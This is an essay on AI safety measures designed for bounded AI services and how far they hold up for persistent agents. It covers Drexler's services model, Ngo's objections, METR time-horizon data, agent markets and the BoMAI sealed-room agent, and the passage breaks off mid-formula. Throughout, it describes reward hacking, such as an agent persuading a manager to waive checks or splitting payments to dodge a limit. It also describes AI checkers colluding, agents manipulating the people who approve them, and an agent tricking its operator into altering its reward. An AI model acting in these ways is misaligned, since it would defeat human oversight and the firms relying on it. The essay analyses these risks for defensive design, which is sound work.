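# Safety measures built for bounded AI services, and what remains of them when persistent agents dominate

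## What separates a bounded service from a persistent agent

A bounded service is an AI system that does one kind of task with limited time, resources and access, and then stops. A translation program, for example, takes in text and returns a translation. A persistent agent is a general AI system that pursues goals over many steps for hours, days or longer, keeping memory and acting through tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a company's payment software. Engineers can use the same underlying model for both, but the two differ in their assignment, their training, and what the surrounding software lets the model store and access.

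The distinction matters because several proposals for controlling AI systems depend on the limits of a bounded service. One proposal is to build AI as a collection of separate services, and another is to seal an agent in a room until its task ends. Some proposals change the training, either by rewarding only short-term results or, in a method called MONA, by having an overseer (the person or system that judges an agent's actions) approve each step as it comes. The rest cap how long an agent runs, make it indifferent to running longer, narrow the channels between its parts, or wipe its working memory after each job. Developers now build agents that lack most of those limits, and how much of the protection remains is an open question.

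The vocabulary of services comes from the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described AI systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong adds bounded results to the definition and contrasts such a service with an agent that has open-ended goals and no time limit. A bounded service can still be powerful, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) treats translation as a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. Drexler also expected systems of services to do everything people want from a general agent, but *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) disputed this forecast.

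### One firm, two ways of buying

A firm that buys parts from about forty suppliers could use a chain of services to handle the paperwork. The first reads an invoice and returns the supplier's number, the order number and the amount. The second looks up the order and the delivery note and returns either a match or the size of the discrepancy. The third proposes a payment, with a date and an account from the firm's own register, and a clerk approves it. Each service then starts on the next invoice and keeps nothing from the last.

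In the other arrangement, the firm hands purchasing to a single agent, told to keep the factory supplied as cheaply as it can. The agent runs for months with a memory file, a mailbox and the right to make payments. Unlike the chain, it can recall that a supplier delivered late in spring, ask a competitor for a quote, notice that two invoices with different order numbers bill the same crate of valves, and withhold payment while it resolves the discrepancy. A firm might want an agent for these abilities, but they also mean that a mistake, or a goal slightly different from the firm's, can affect months of email and payments, whereas the chain would have confined it to one invoice.

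### How training shapes what a system pursues

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program or a person returns a number (the reward), and training makes actions followed by high reward more likely. This method has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review. Purchasing involves both kinds of work. A program can check whether an invoice matches an order, but it may take a year to tell whether the firm treated a supplier wisely.

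An episode is the stretch of interaction over which the training process adds up reward. What comes later does not count. The optimization horizon is the number of future steps of reward that the process counts when it judges a single action, and it can be much shorter than the episode. Write r(t) for the reward at step t and h for the horizon. In the simplest version, the process scores an action at step t by the sum

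r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+h−1)

and cuts the sum short if the episode ends first. With h = 1 only the immediate reward counts. Researchers call training with a very short horizon myopic.

The length of the horizon can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose the purchasing agent earns one point per invoice and settles one invoice per step. It could instead spend a step persuading the finance manager to waive the checks on large orders, earn nothing for that step, and then settle two invoices per step. With a horizon of one step, settling the invoice scores 1 and the persuasion scores 0. With a horizon of three, settling invoices scores 3 and the persuasion scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, so training now favours the persuasion. The same calculation would favour patient price negotiation, which the firm does want, so lengthening the horizon makes both more likely without distinguishing between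 them.

If the firm wanted those checks, the waiver is a case of reward hacking, which means getting high reward by behaviour the designer did not want. Cruder versions, such as approving every invoice unread, need no planning. Current models still do this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, explains in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that when it revised its test tasks in January 2026, it changed or dropped some partly because they were easy to reward-hack.

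Training is divided into episodes, while an agent's work in deployment is divided into runs, each a continuous stretch of work from the assignment to the stop. An episode and a run can differ in length. A model trained in hour-long episodes may work for a month, and what it pursues during that month depends on what it happened to learn. Limiting the reward to each episode does not determine how far ahead the model's goals reach. It might even have acquired a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the episode ends, although the episode's reward does not depend on those later events.

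### Four limits and the dangers they were meant to remove

The matching service's task ends when it returns its answer. With an open-ended goal, more time, money and access nearly always help, and a shutdown nearly always hurts. The classic worry about powerful agents is that gathering resources and avoiding interruption serve almost any goal. Drexler accepted that this is true of many goals, though not all, and it seems to be true of "Keep the factory supplied". Even with a deadline of 31 December, a bigger budget and fewer interruptions would still help for most of the year.

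A short optimization horizon is meant to guard against plans whose early steps look harmless and whose payoff comes later, like the waiver in the calculation above. Training that never rewards an action for its later consequences doesn't directly encourage such plans. Strictly, "myopic" means having a horizon of about one step, but Ngo's summary of the services model uses the word more loosely, for a system focused on performance in the current episode. An episode could be thousands of steps long, so a system that is myopic in this looser sense can still plan a good deal.

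A service that keeps no memory between runs cannot build on its earlier work, but its errors don't carry over either. Suppose a fraudster emails the firm with "our new bank details". If the invoice reader accepts them, one proposed payment is wrong, and the clerk or the register may catch it. If the agent saves the details to its memory file, it may pay the fraudster every month until someone checks. Memory also lets an agent carry a plan from one run to the next, or learn which clerk approves things without reading them. These risks don't require a dedicated memory file, because information can also accumulate in old emails, notes in the order system and half-finished drafts.

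The last limit is on interfaces, the channels through which components pass data or requests to each other, including the rules on what may pass. The invoice reader can pass only three fields to the matching service. It can get the amount wrong, but it can't send the clerk an argument, place an order, or arrange anything with another system. A mailbox is also an interface, but it carries any text to and from anyone. Narrow interfaces were meant to stop a faulty or badly aimed component from spreading its influence by persuading people, colluding with other AI systems, or acting outside its job.

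In the chain of services, the limits take no extra work because they follow from how engineers divided up the task. For the agent, developers have to make each limit a design constraint, built into its training, software or permissions whatever its task. The limits also depend on one another. If the firm wipes the agent's memory every night but leaves it the mailbox, the agent can read its sent messages in the morning and pick up where it left off.

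### How far practice has moved

In early 2023, an agent that could run a firm's purchasing for months was not a serious prospect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of the change since then, METR's 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time t. The chance depends on a − b log t, and the horizon is the t at which it falls to one half. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

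In METR's table of January 2026, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours (The Decoder, May 2026), more than 270 times that of GPT-4.

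METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, has carried a warning since May that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the January task suite. This is because only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks. If *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information correctly, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months. Models did much worse on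 work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

The early part of this rise in time horizons may overstate the models' progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

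The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The figure is still relevant to persistent agents because of how METR defines a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be split among parallel workers. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. For the firm, processing a thousand invoices is a short task, while dealing with a difficult supplier for a year is a long one. Rising horizons therefore reflect progress on the kind of work that is hardest to divide into services, at least where a program can check the outcome.

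Results on everyday work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone complete 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee. People who expect systems of services to stay competitive can fairly point to these results, because an agent that fails at two out of three half-day tasks needs frequent checking, and services divide work into small pieces that can be checked. But agents are improving quickly,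 and OpenAI's figure for the longer tasks was only 13% as recently as March. Companies are also not waiting for agents to become more reliable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) already discusses models whose actions may unfold over days or weeks.

### Three questions for each measure

The same three questions apply to every safety measure developed for bounded services. What does it assume about the system? Does that assumption still hold when the system is an agent that works for days with memory and tools? Which part of the measure can developers keep as a design constraint, and what would they give up by keeping it?

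A bookkeeping rule illustrates these questions. Suppose the firm requires a clerk's signature on any payment above 5,000 euros. The rule assumes that each payment is a separate decision. This is true for the chain, which handles one invoice at a time and doesn't decide what the firm orders. But the agent also places the orders, so it can split a 12,000-euro purchase into three over six weeks, perhaps only because its training rewarded orders that went through quickly. Part of the rule is still worth keeping. The payment software can add up what each supplier receives over a quarter and stop the agent at a fixed total. The drawbacks are that the clerk has to judge a quarter's dealings instead of a single invoice, and that the limit will sometimes halt the agent in the middle of an urgent order.

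## Drexler's system of separate services

The firm's chain of services can process an invoice, but it can't find a new supplier of valves or work out why the castings keep cracking. Drexler's 2019 report claimed that a large enough collection of such services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), could do anything a general agent could. "Comprehensive" here means much the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a system that can handle any task people can.

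The collection can grow to cover everything because some of its services build other services. When no existing service can do a job, the development services build one that can. AI research breaks down into tasks such as designing training methods, searching for better network designs and testing the results. By 2017 researchers had begun to automate several of these tasks, and Drexler expected them to automate the rest gradually. He thought AI could improve as fast under CAIS as in the older picture of runaway AI, in which a single agent rewrites itself to become smarter. Under CAIS, the improvement would happen across the whole research process, and no component would have to modify itself.

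Drexler applied the idea to a warning from safety researchers that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He answered that cancer research consists of many jobs, which separate systems could do. These systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals for funding. None would be given the overall goal of curing cancer, so none would have a reason to kidnap anyone. Humans would keep control of the budget and of trials on patients, as law and medical ethics already require.

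Something still has to find the right service for each request, and for this Drexler borrowed a technique from online shopping. A neural network can turn an object into an embedding, a list of tens to thousands of numbers, so that similar objects get similar lists. If q is the list for a task and k is the list for a service, the fit between them is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

which is close to 1 for a good match and usually close to 0 for an unrelated pair. The system sends the task to the service with the highest value. Drexler pictured services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A task that falls into a gap goes to a slower service that trains a new one, and if that fails, to a still slower one that does original research. The lookup itself is cheap, since the retailer Alibaba was already using such a method in 2018 to match products with customers by the billion. But it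 only finds a service for a task that somebody has already described. Deciding that cracked castings call for a metallurgist first and a lawyer second is a different problem, and it became one of the main points of dispute.

### How the limits are meant to add up to safety

Drexler's case for safety begins with the single service. A bounded task gives a system little use for extra money, time or influence. Many people in the field worried that stronger optimization would make AI more dangerous, but Drexler argued that for bounded tasks it does the opposite, provided that developers charge the system for what it uses and what it disturbs. A simple version of such a score is

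Q − aC − bE

where Q is the quality of the result, C is the computing used, E is the unwanted effect on people, and developers choose the weights a and b. Planning for next month's invoices can't raise Q, which depends only on the invoice at hand, but it does raise C. The harder the developers optimize, the less of this planning survives. They can even set a far above the real price of computing, just to squeeze out spare capacity. Components optimized this way, Drexler wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This assumes that developers can measure E, and that training on short tasks produces systems that look no further ahead, which is disputed.

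The invoice reader also stays the same while it works. Developers collect records from every copy in use, train a new version in one place, test it and release it, much as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from its whole fleet. The test results therefore still describe the system a month after its release. If an agent learns on the job, its developers have tested only an earlier version of it.

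The next measure is to limit the information each component receives. Engineers often can't interpret the inside of a neural network or the signals that two networks exchange, but they can control what goes in. A component cannot pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. If the invoice reader never receives the firm's bank password, it can't reveal the password to the matching service. A capable system may infer some of what people withhold, but Drexler thought such inference had limits, because nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from physics alone. The boundaries between components are also good places to monitor for unusual requests. A system that organizes food production can be expected to call on services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service that synthesizes neurotoxins should set off a warning.

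The components might still cooperate to deceive the people who use them. A familiar objection to checking one superintelligent system with another was that the two would collude. Drexler replies that collusion requires particular conditions that engineers can change. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had urged him to write up this argument around 1990.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
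|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many systems |
| it works even if some refuse to join | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems share a history and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | they decide once and see little of what the others do |
| all of them know that this is the situation | they lack knowledge of the situation in common |

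Suppose the firm wants a new supplier of valves. It asks three systems from different developers for proposals, and three more to criticize the proposals. Each system is a fixed copy with no memory of earlier rounds, and none receives a list of the others. A proposer that tried to steer the order to a bad supplier would succeed only if all three critics, which had never dealt with it before, failed to object. Most of this protection comes from the differences between the critics rather than their number. If each critic misses one flawed proposal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same one only once in a thousand. But if the critics are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three may miss the same one in ten, and the second and third add nothing.

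In the worst case theorists have described, superintelligent systems deduce one another's existence and collude without communicating. Drexler responded that such systems would also deduce that some of the others were specialists with opposing roles, and would see that deception was too risky. This seems right if the others are different, but a system that deduced that its critics were copies of itself might conclude that the risk was acceptable.

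In Drexler's system, people make the large decisions. He accepted that competition would push armies and banks to hand fast choices over to AI, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer a set of excellent options, from which even an executive in a hurry can choose. He therefore expected senior people to keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

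Drexler did not claim that this system solves the problem of controlling AI. Services that can build any AI system can build a dangerous agent, and he saw no sharp line between a pool of services and an agent. Services that feed into one another might start to behave like an agent even if nobody designed them to. Selection could also lead to agent-like behavior, because a firm keeps the services it finds useful and scraps the rest. The remaining services will tend to have traits that keep them in use, whether or not any of them has self-preservation as a goal.

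### Work that resists division

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that this would last. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

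One of his examples was his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while the impression changed as he wrote. It isn't clear how one service could do the understanding and another the writing, or what the first would pass to the second. The firm would have the same trouble dividing up its dealings with a difficult supplier. Whoever writes the next email has to know about the late delivery in spring, the tone of the last phone call and the competitor's quote, and may not know in advance which of these will matter.

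Ngo objected to the requirement that people define each module's job and understand what passes between modules, not to modules themselves. He thought researchers were not clever enough to design the best divisions. Even on the comparatively simple tasks of 2019, networks trained as a whole were beating hand-designed arrangements. He added that if any useful division counts as a set of services, then the lobes of the human brain do too, and together they are as dangerous as any agent.

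Drexler's report contains a partial answer. He argues that human organizations handle every complex task by dividing it, and that giving the whole task to one opaque system only reproduces the division inside, where nobody can see it. His most striking evidence was a translation network in which a managing component sends fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of a pool of thousands. The experts started with the same design and specialized during training, and the arrangement made it practical to increase model capacity a thousandfold. This is good evidence that dividing labour is efficient. But the training process determined how the experts specialized, and their specialties are peculiar and don't correspond to human jobs, so the example fits Ngo's view at least as well as Drexler's.

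Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If the invoice reader, the negotiator and the legal adviser all need to understand language, people and money, building that understanding three times would be wasteful. A single system that had it, and could learn a new task as quickly as a person does, would not need retraining for each job. It would then be the general system that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler had allowed for some sharing, with modules trained on overlapping subjects and one service working for many others, but he expected the returns to fall as developers extended a single system to all of human knowledge.

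### Who directs the services

Even if every service is narrow and safe, something has to combine them for a new job. Ngo argued that this overseer service needs a broad understanding of the world and probably very long training episodes, because it has to carry out complex plans and watch how they turn out. If it had a goal of its own, it would be dangerous, because it could use all the other services. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too. The question of whether divided systems can compete would then apply to the overseer itself, whose task seems the hardest to divide.

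A person could do the job instead, but Ngo expected that arrangement to be temporary. If one AI gives strategic advice that a company's chief executive can't improve on, and another carries it out better than the staff could, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than the others under discussion.

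The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a broader economic argument that "tool AIs", which only compute and advise, will lose to agents that act. A firm whose system places orders itself is faster than a competitor whose system waits for a clerk to read each recommendation. The system that acts can also learn from the results of its choices and choose what to try next, so it may give better advice too.

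Drexler's distinction between fast decisions and strategy answers part of this argument. Most firms choose a new main supplier perhaps once a year, and waiting a day for a person to consider the choice does them very little harm. But the distinction leaves people in control of fewer decisions than it first appears to, because the purchasing agent's small choices add up to strategy: which quote to request, which email to leave unanswered, which invoice to query. By the time a person sees the options, those choices may have determined what they are. People can keep formal authority for years in this way while agents make the decisions that matter.

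Ngo predicted that, in the long run, unified agents would overtake systems of services even if services came first, because agents would be more efficiently structured and would put more effort into improving themselves. He didn't trust the world's governments to prevent this by agreement. But he thought a superintelligent system of services would be much less likely than an agent to cause a catastrophe, so he and Drexler disagreed mainly about which would exist.

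### What language models changed

Large language models, which neither side had foreseen in detail, bear out Ngo's point about shared faculties. Drexler had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but developers trained single models on vast amounts of text, and the same model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 Drexler accepted that this seriously weakened his argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He also accepted that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought.

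Drexler did not give up his model of separate services. A general system is easy to adapt to a narrow role, through further training or simply through instructions, and most companies in 2023 were using language models in this way. For example, a language model might read an invoice, return three fields and keep nothing. Developers can leave out memory and communication with other models. On this view, a service is a role, and it matters little that the same language model could fill many others.

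This reply preserves the services model as a description of how companies can use AI, but it changes the safety case. In 2019, an invoice reader was supposed to be incapable of planning a fraud because optimization had removed every ability it didn't need. A language model in the same role has that ability, even if the job gives it no occasion to use it. Drexler noted that such models can play the part of an agent with harmful aims if someone prompts them to. Limits on information also change, because a model trained on much of the internet already has most general knowledge. The firm can still withhold particular facts, such as passwords, the names of the other checkers, or whether a payment is real or a test.

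Services also become less diverse when a few large models supply most of them, and the proposer and its critic may well be the same model under different instructions. Drexler thought that training and prompting could make them different enough. Different training data plausibly would, but it's harder to see how different instructions could remove a blind spot that the model acquired in training.

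### When dividing the work pays

An example with invented figures shows why people can expect opposite outcomes from the same technology. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which goes right 98% of the time. A single agent doing all ten unchecked succeeds in 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of cases. If ten services do one step each, and a check after each step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, each step goes right 99.8% of the time and the whole job succeeds in 98% of cases. But each of the nine handovers may also lose something that a later step needed. If that happens 3% of the time, only 0.97⁹, or 76%, of jobs get through the handovers intact, and the overall success rate falls to about 75%, below the single agent's 82%.

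For invoices, the loss at each handover is close to zero, because three fields contain everything the next step needs. For a year of dealing with a difficult supplier, it could be far more than 3%. Drexler and Ngo both argued from examples that suited their positions. A fair experiment would give the two arrangements the same underlying model, tools and total computing budget, and vary how closely the steps depend on one another. Without equal budgets, a team of ten could do better simply because it used ten times as much computation.

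The rise in METR's time horizons is some evidence in favor of integrated agents over separate services, since the gains came on tasks that are awkward to divide. But it doesn't show that a divided system built from the same models would have done worse.

Specialized services have an advantage on price. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the most capable model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will go on choosing cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, specialized ones may still cost slightly less. The argument is convincing for tasks like reading invoices, but weaker for work where one bad decision costs more than a year of computing, because a firm would probably pay for the best system it could get. A firm could also use both, with an agent that does the thinking itself and hires cheap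 services for the routine parts. That would look like a system of services from outside, but Ngo's overseer would be running it.

### Patchwork AGI and markets of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Drexler as a forerunner and update his idea. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent takes the assignment and delegates. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the documents, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trend. The first then assembles the report.

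Part of the case rests on how uneven current models are. The paper notes that they can reason at the level of a doctoral student and then fail at something trivial, and that most of them can manage software tasks of less than three hours. The three-hour figure is out of date, given the time horizons METR measured in 2026. Poor results on work that needs judgment suggest that the unevenness has lasted longer.

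The components here are already agents that use tools, pursue goals and may buy skills from one another. The first step of Drexler's argument, that a bounded task gives a system no use for extra resources, therefore no longer applies to them. A better program for distributing tasks could quite suddenly turn a loose network into a general system that no one designed as a whole, and there might be no clear moment at which it happened. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve, and for small clusters that exchange unusual amounts of data over long periods. People might even belong to the network as hired specialists, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives, which is the reverse of what Drexler expected.

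When the components are no longer bounded, safety has to come from the rules of exchange. The proposal is a market, or "virtual agent economy", in which agents trade services behind controlled boundaries. They would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and people would approve payments, messages and code execution before any of these affected the outside world. Firewalls would divide the market into compartments, so that an agent that executes code, for example, could reach an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Each agent would register under an identity tied to a legal owner, with a role that determines what it may do and read. For risky work it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

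The market would also keep a ledger of transactions and decisions that nobody can quietly rewrite. Each entry carries a code computed from its own content and from the code of the entry before:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n−1))

H is a function whose output changes unpredictably whenever its input changes. Altering an old entry changes its code and every code after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the alteration. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents to the decision that caused it.

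Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which they call the leakage problem. The market is useful only if it affects the real world, but every channel that lets it do so is also a way out of the market. They also recognize that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but concede that the risk of complex tasks is hard to price in advance.

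A market looks more vulnerable to collusion than Drexler's design. His protection depended on systems that differ from one another, decide once, and see little of what the others do. In a market, agents trade repeatedly and watch each other's prices. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high under such conditions without exchanging messages, and Tomašev and colleagues cite this work as a warning. They also see an advantage in the possibility that many agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. This would have concerned Drexler, because cross purposes made the critics in his design useful. The paper's remedies, such as searching transaction records for circular trades and confiscating deposits, apply after agents have begun to collude, while Drexler wanted to remove the conditions for collusion beforehand.

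A market might still be easier to govern than a single mind, as the paper argues, because regulators can see transactions but not thoughts. That advantage covers only work that passes through the market, because if one agent can do the whole job internally, regulators have no transactions to inspect.

### If one agent does the work

Suppose a single agent at the firm turns out to buy parts better than any combination of specialists. The firm can no longer rely on its systems being unable to do more than their jobs, but it can still divide what they are permitted to do. The agent may choose suppliers while separate software holds the bank details and makes the payments, and a person outside purchasing decides when to install a new version of the agent. That last rule preserves Drexler's separation of development from use, provided that the agent can't rewrite its own instructions between versions.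 Each division adds a handover, so it makes sense to divide the work where little information has to cross, as at the payment, and to let the agent handle the whole negotiation.

Independent checking also survives, but the firm has to arrange the independence deliberately. It could give the quotes and delivery records to a second model from another developer, and ask it to choose a supplier before showing it the agent's choice. If the checker saw the agent's reasoning first, it would be judging how persuasive that reasoning was. Doing part of the work twice costs money, and a cheap checker may not understand a good agent's better ideas, so it will object to the very decisions the firm bought the agent to make. A sensible compromise is to check choices that are expensive to reverse, such as a three-year contract, and let the agent place small orders, such as a box of bolts, without a check.

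When one agent replaces separate services, the record of what passes between parts shrinks, because most of what the services would have sent one another now stays inside the agent. The firm can still record what the agent exchanges with everything else, including emails, payments, calls to other software, and anything it writes to its memory file. It can chain these entries together, as in the market's ledger, on a machine the agent can't write to. The ledger will show that the agent dropped a supplier in March, but it may not show why. A busy agent could also produce more entries in a month than a clerk could read in a year, so another AI system will have to do most of the reading. The firm should make sure that this system isn't a copy of the agent.

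## An agent in a sealed room whose episode ends when the door opens

Splitting permissions and adding a checker limit what a capable agent can do, but the agent may still have an incentive to seek more power. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) tries to remove that incentive. It proposes a general agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that would gain nothing from power outside the room where it works. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reworks part of the mathematics. BoMAI is the clearest case of using the end of an episode to contain an agent.

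Cohen and colleagues were concerned about an extreme form of reward hacking. A reinforcement learner is useful as long as doing the task is its best way to get reward. A capable enough learner might get more reward by taking control of whatever supplies it, setting it to the maximum, and stopping anyone from interfering. They argue that no designer can close every such loophole, and that taking control would be the correct choice for a system built to maximize reward. They therefore looked for a setting in which the system would gain nothing by taking control.

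### The room and the button

BoMAI runs on a computer without a network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps and a time limit. The operator can open the room's only door by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The computer then enters a reward of 0 and an empty reply for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

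Cohen and colleagues designed a physically sealed room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, out of reach, so the operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They also considered whether someone outside could follow the operator's movements from the neutrinos a human body blocks, about one every few years. They thought a nation or a large company could afford such a room.

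The operator is there to judge the agent's answers. Cohen and colleagues say that this human presence is not a safety measure, and a program can take the operator's place where it can score the answers. BoMAI keeps the full record of earlier episodes and learns from all of it, unlike a system that wipes its memory after each session. Only the sum of rewards it tries to maximize resets to zero with each episode.

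### Why outside power earns nothing

The safety argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. Its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Changing the outside world therefore cannot help BoMAI get the reward it is trying to maximize.

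An agent's choice between honest work and seeking outside power can depend on whether it counts only the current episode's reward. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each worth at most 1 point. An honest plan earns 8 points in every episode. A plan to gain outside power earns only 6 in the current episode because it distracts from the work, but it then lets the agent control its own reward and earn the full 10 in every later episode.

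| Later episodes that count | Honest plan | Power plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | honest |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | neither |
| 2 | 24 | 26 | power |
| 5 | 48 | 56 | power |

With n later episodes, the honest plan earns 8(n + 1) and the power plan earns 6 + 10n. The honest plan is ahead by 2 − 2n, which is positive only when n is 0.

An agent might also count all later episodes but give each one less weight than the one before. If the weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, the power plan loses 2 now and gains 2γ/(1 − γ) later, so the agent stays honest as long as γ is below one half. If a harder task cuts the reward for honest work to 2 per episode, and the power plan earns 0 now and 10 in each later episode, γ has to be below one fifth. An agent that gives later episodes a small weight may therefore be safe on easy work but dangerous on hard work, where people would most want its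 help.

BoMAI gives later episodes no weight because its algorithm is written to optimize only up to the end of the current episode. Developers can't write the same limit into a large language model's goals, and training the model on episodes doesn't guarantee that its goals will have that limit.

### Two gaps in the argument

Cohen and colleagues found two problems with their own reasoning. First, the four steps describe the real room, but BoMAI starts without knowing how the room works and acts on its beliefs about it. It considers a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's replies and rewards for any sequence of actions. It gives more weight to the models that have predicted well, and at the start of each episode it picks the most probable one to plan with.

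To learn, BoMAI sometimes hands an entire episode to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses the actions. The probability of doing so is

p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the amount of information the agent expects to gain from the episode and η is a constant that the designers set. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and p falls towards zero. In the discussion under Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), he explained why the agent doesn't explore by itself. An agent driven by curiosity alone would have to try killing everyone, just to check that this wasn't some odd way to score points.

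Cohen and colleagues prove that with this arrangement BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its predictions for the actions it takes become as accurate as one likes. It should therefore learn that nothing it does outside the room affects its reward.

The second problem is that two world-models can predict rewards equally well and still differ on what the reward is. When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory. One world-model might identify the reward with the number the operator typed, and another with the number the memory ends up holding. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both predict the same rewards, so ordinary experience cannot distinguish them. But they lead to different behaviour. Under the second model, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that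 ends with someone altering the memory. If the operator typed rewards adding up to 8 and the memory were changed to hold 10, then by this model's measure BoMAI would have used outside power to raise the episode's reward after the episode was over.

### A prior that charges for memory

No evidence can distinguish these two models, so the choice between them must come from the prior, the weight each model gets before any evidence arrives. Cohen and colleagues designed a prior that favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode.

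Each model runs in two phases. During an episode, it must output the operator's replies and the rewards, and it can write only to a small memory of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but cannot produce output. The small memory is enough for an accurate model of the sealed room, because nothing outside can affect the room before the door opens. The model can pause its simulation of the outside world during the episode and resume it afterwards. A model in which the reward depends on later tampering must simulate the operator's later actions outside the room before it outputs the reward, using only the small memory.

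The prior then charges for that memory. Apart from a factor for the size of the program, a model's starting weight is proportional to

β^(ℓ + log₂ S)

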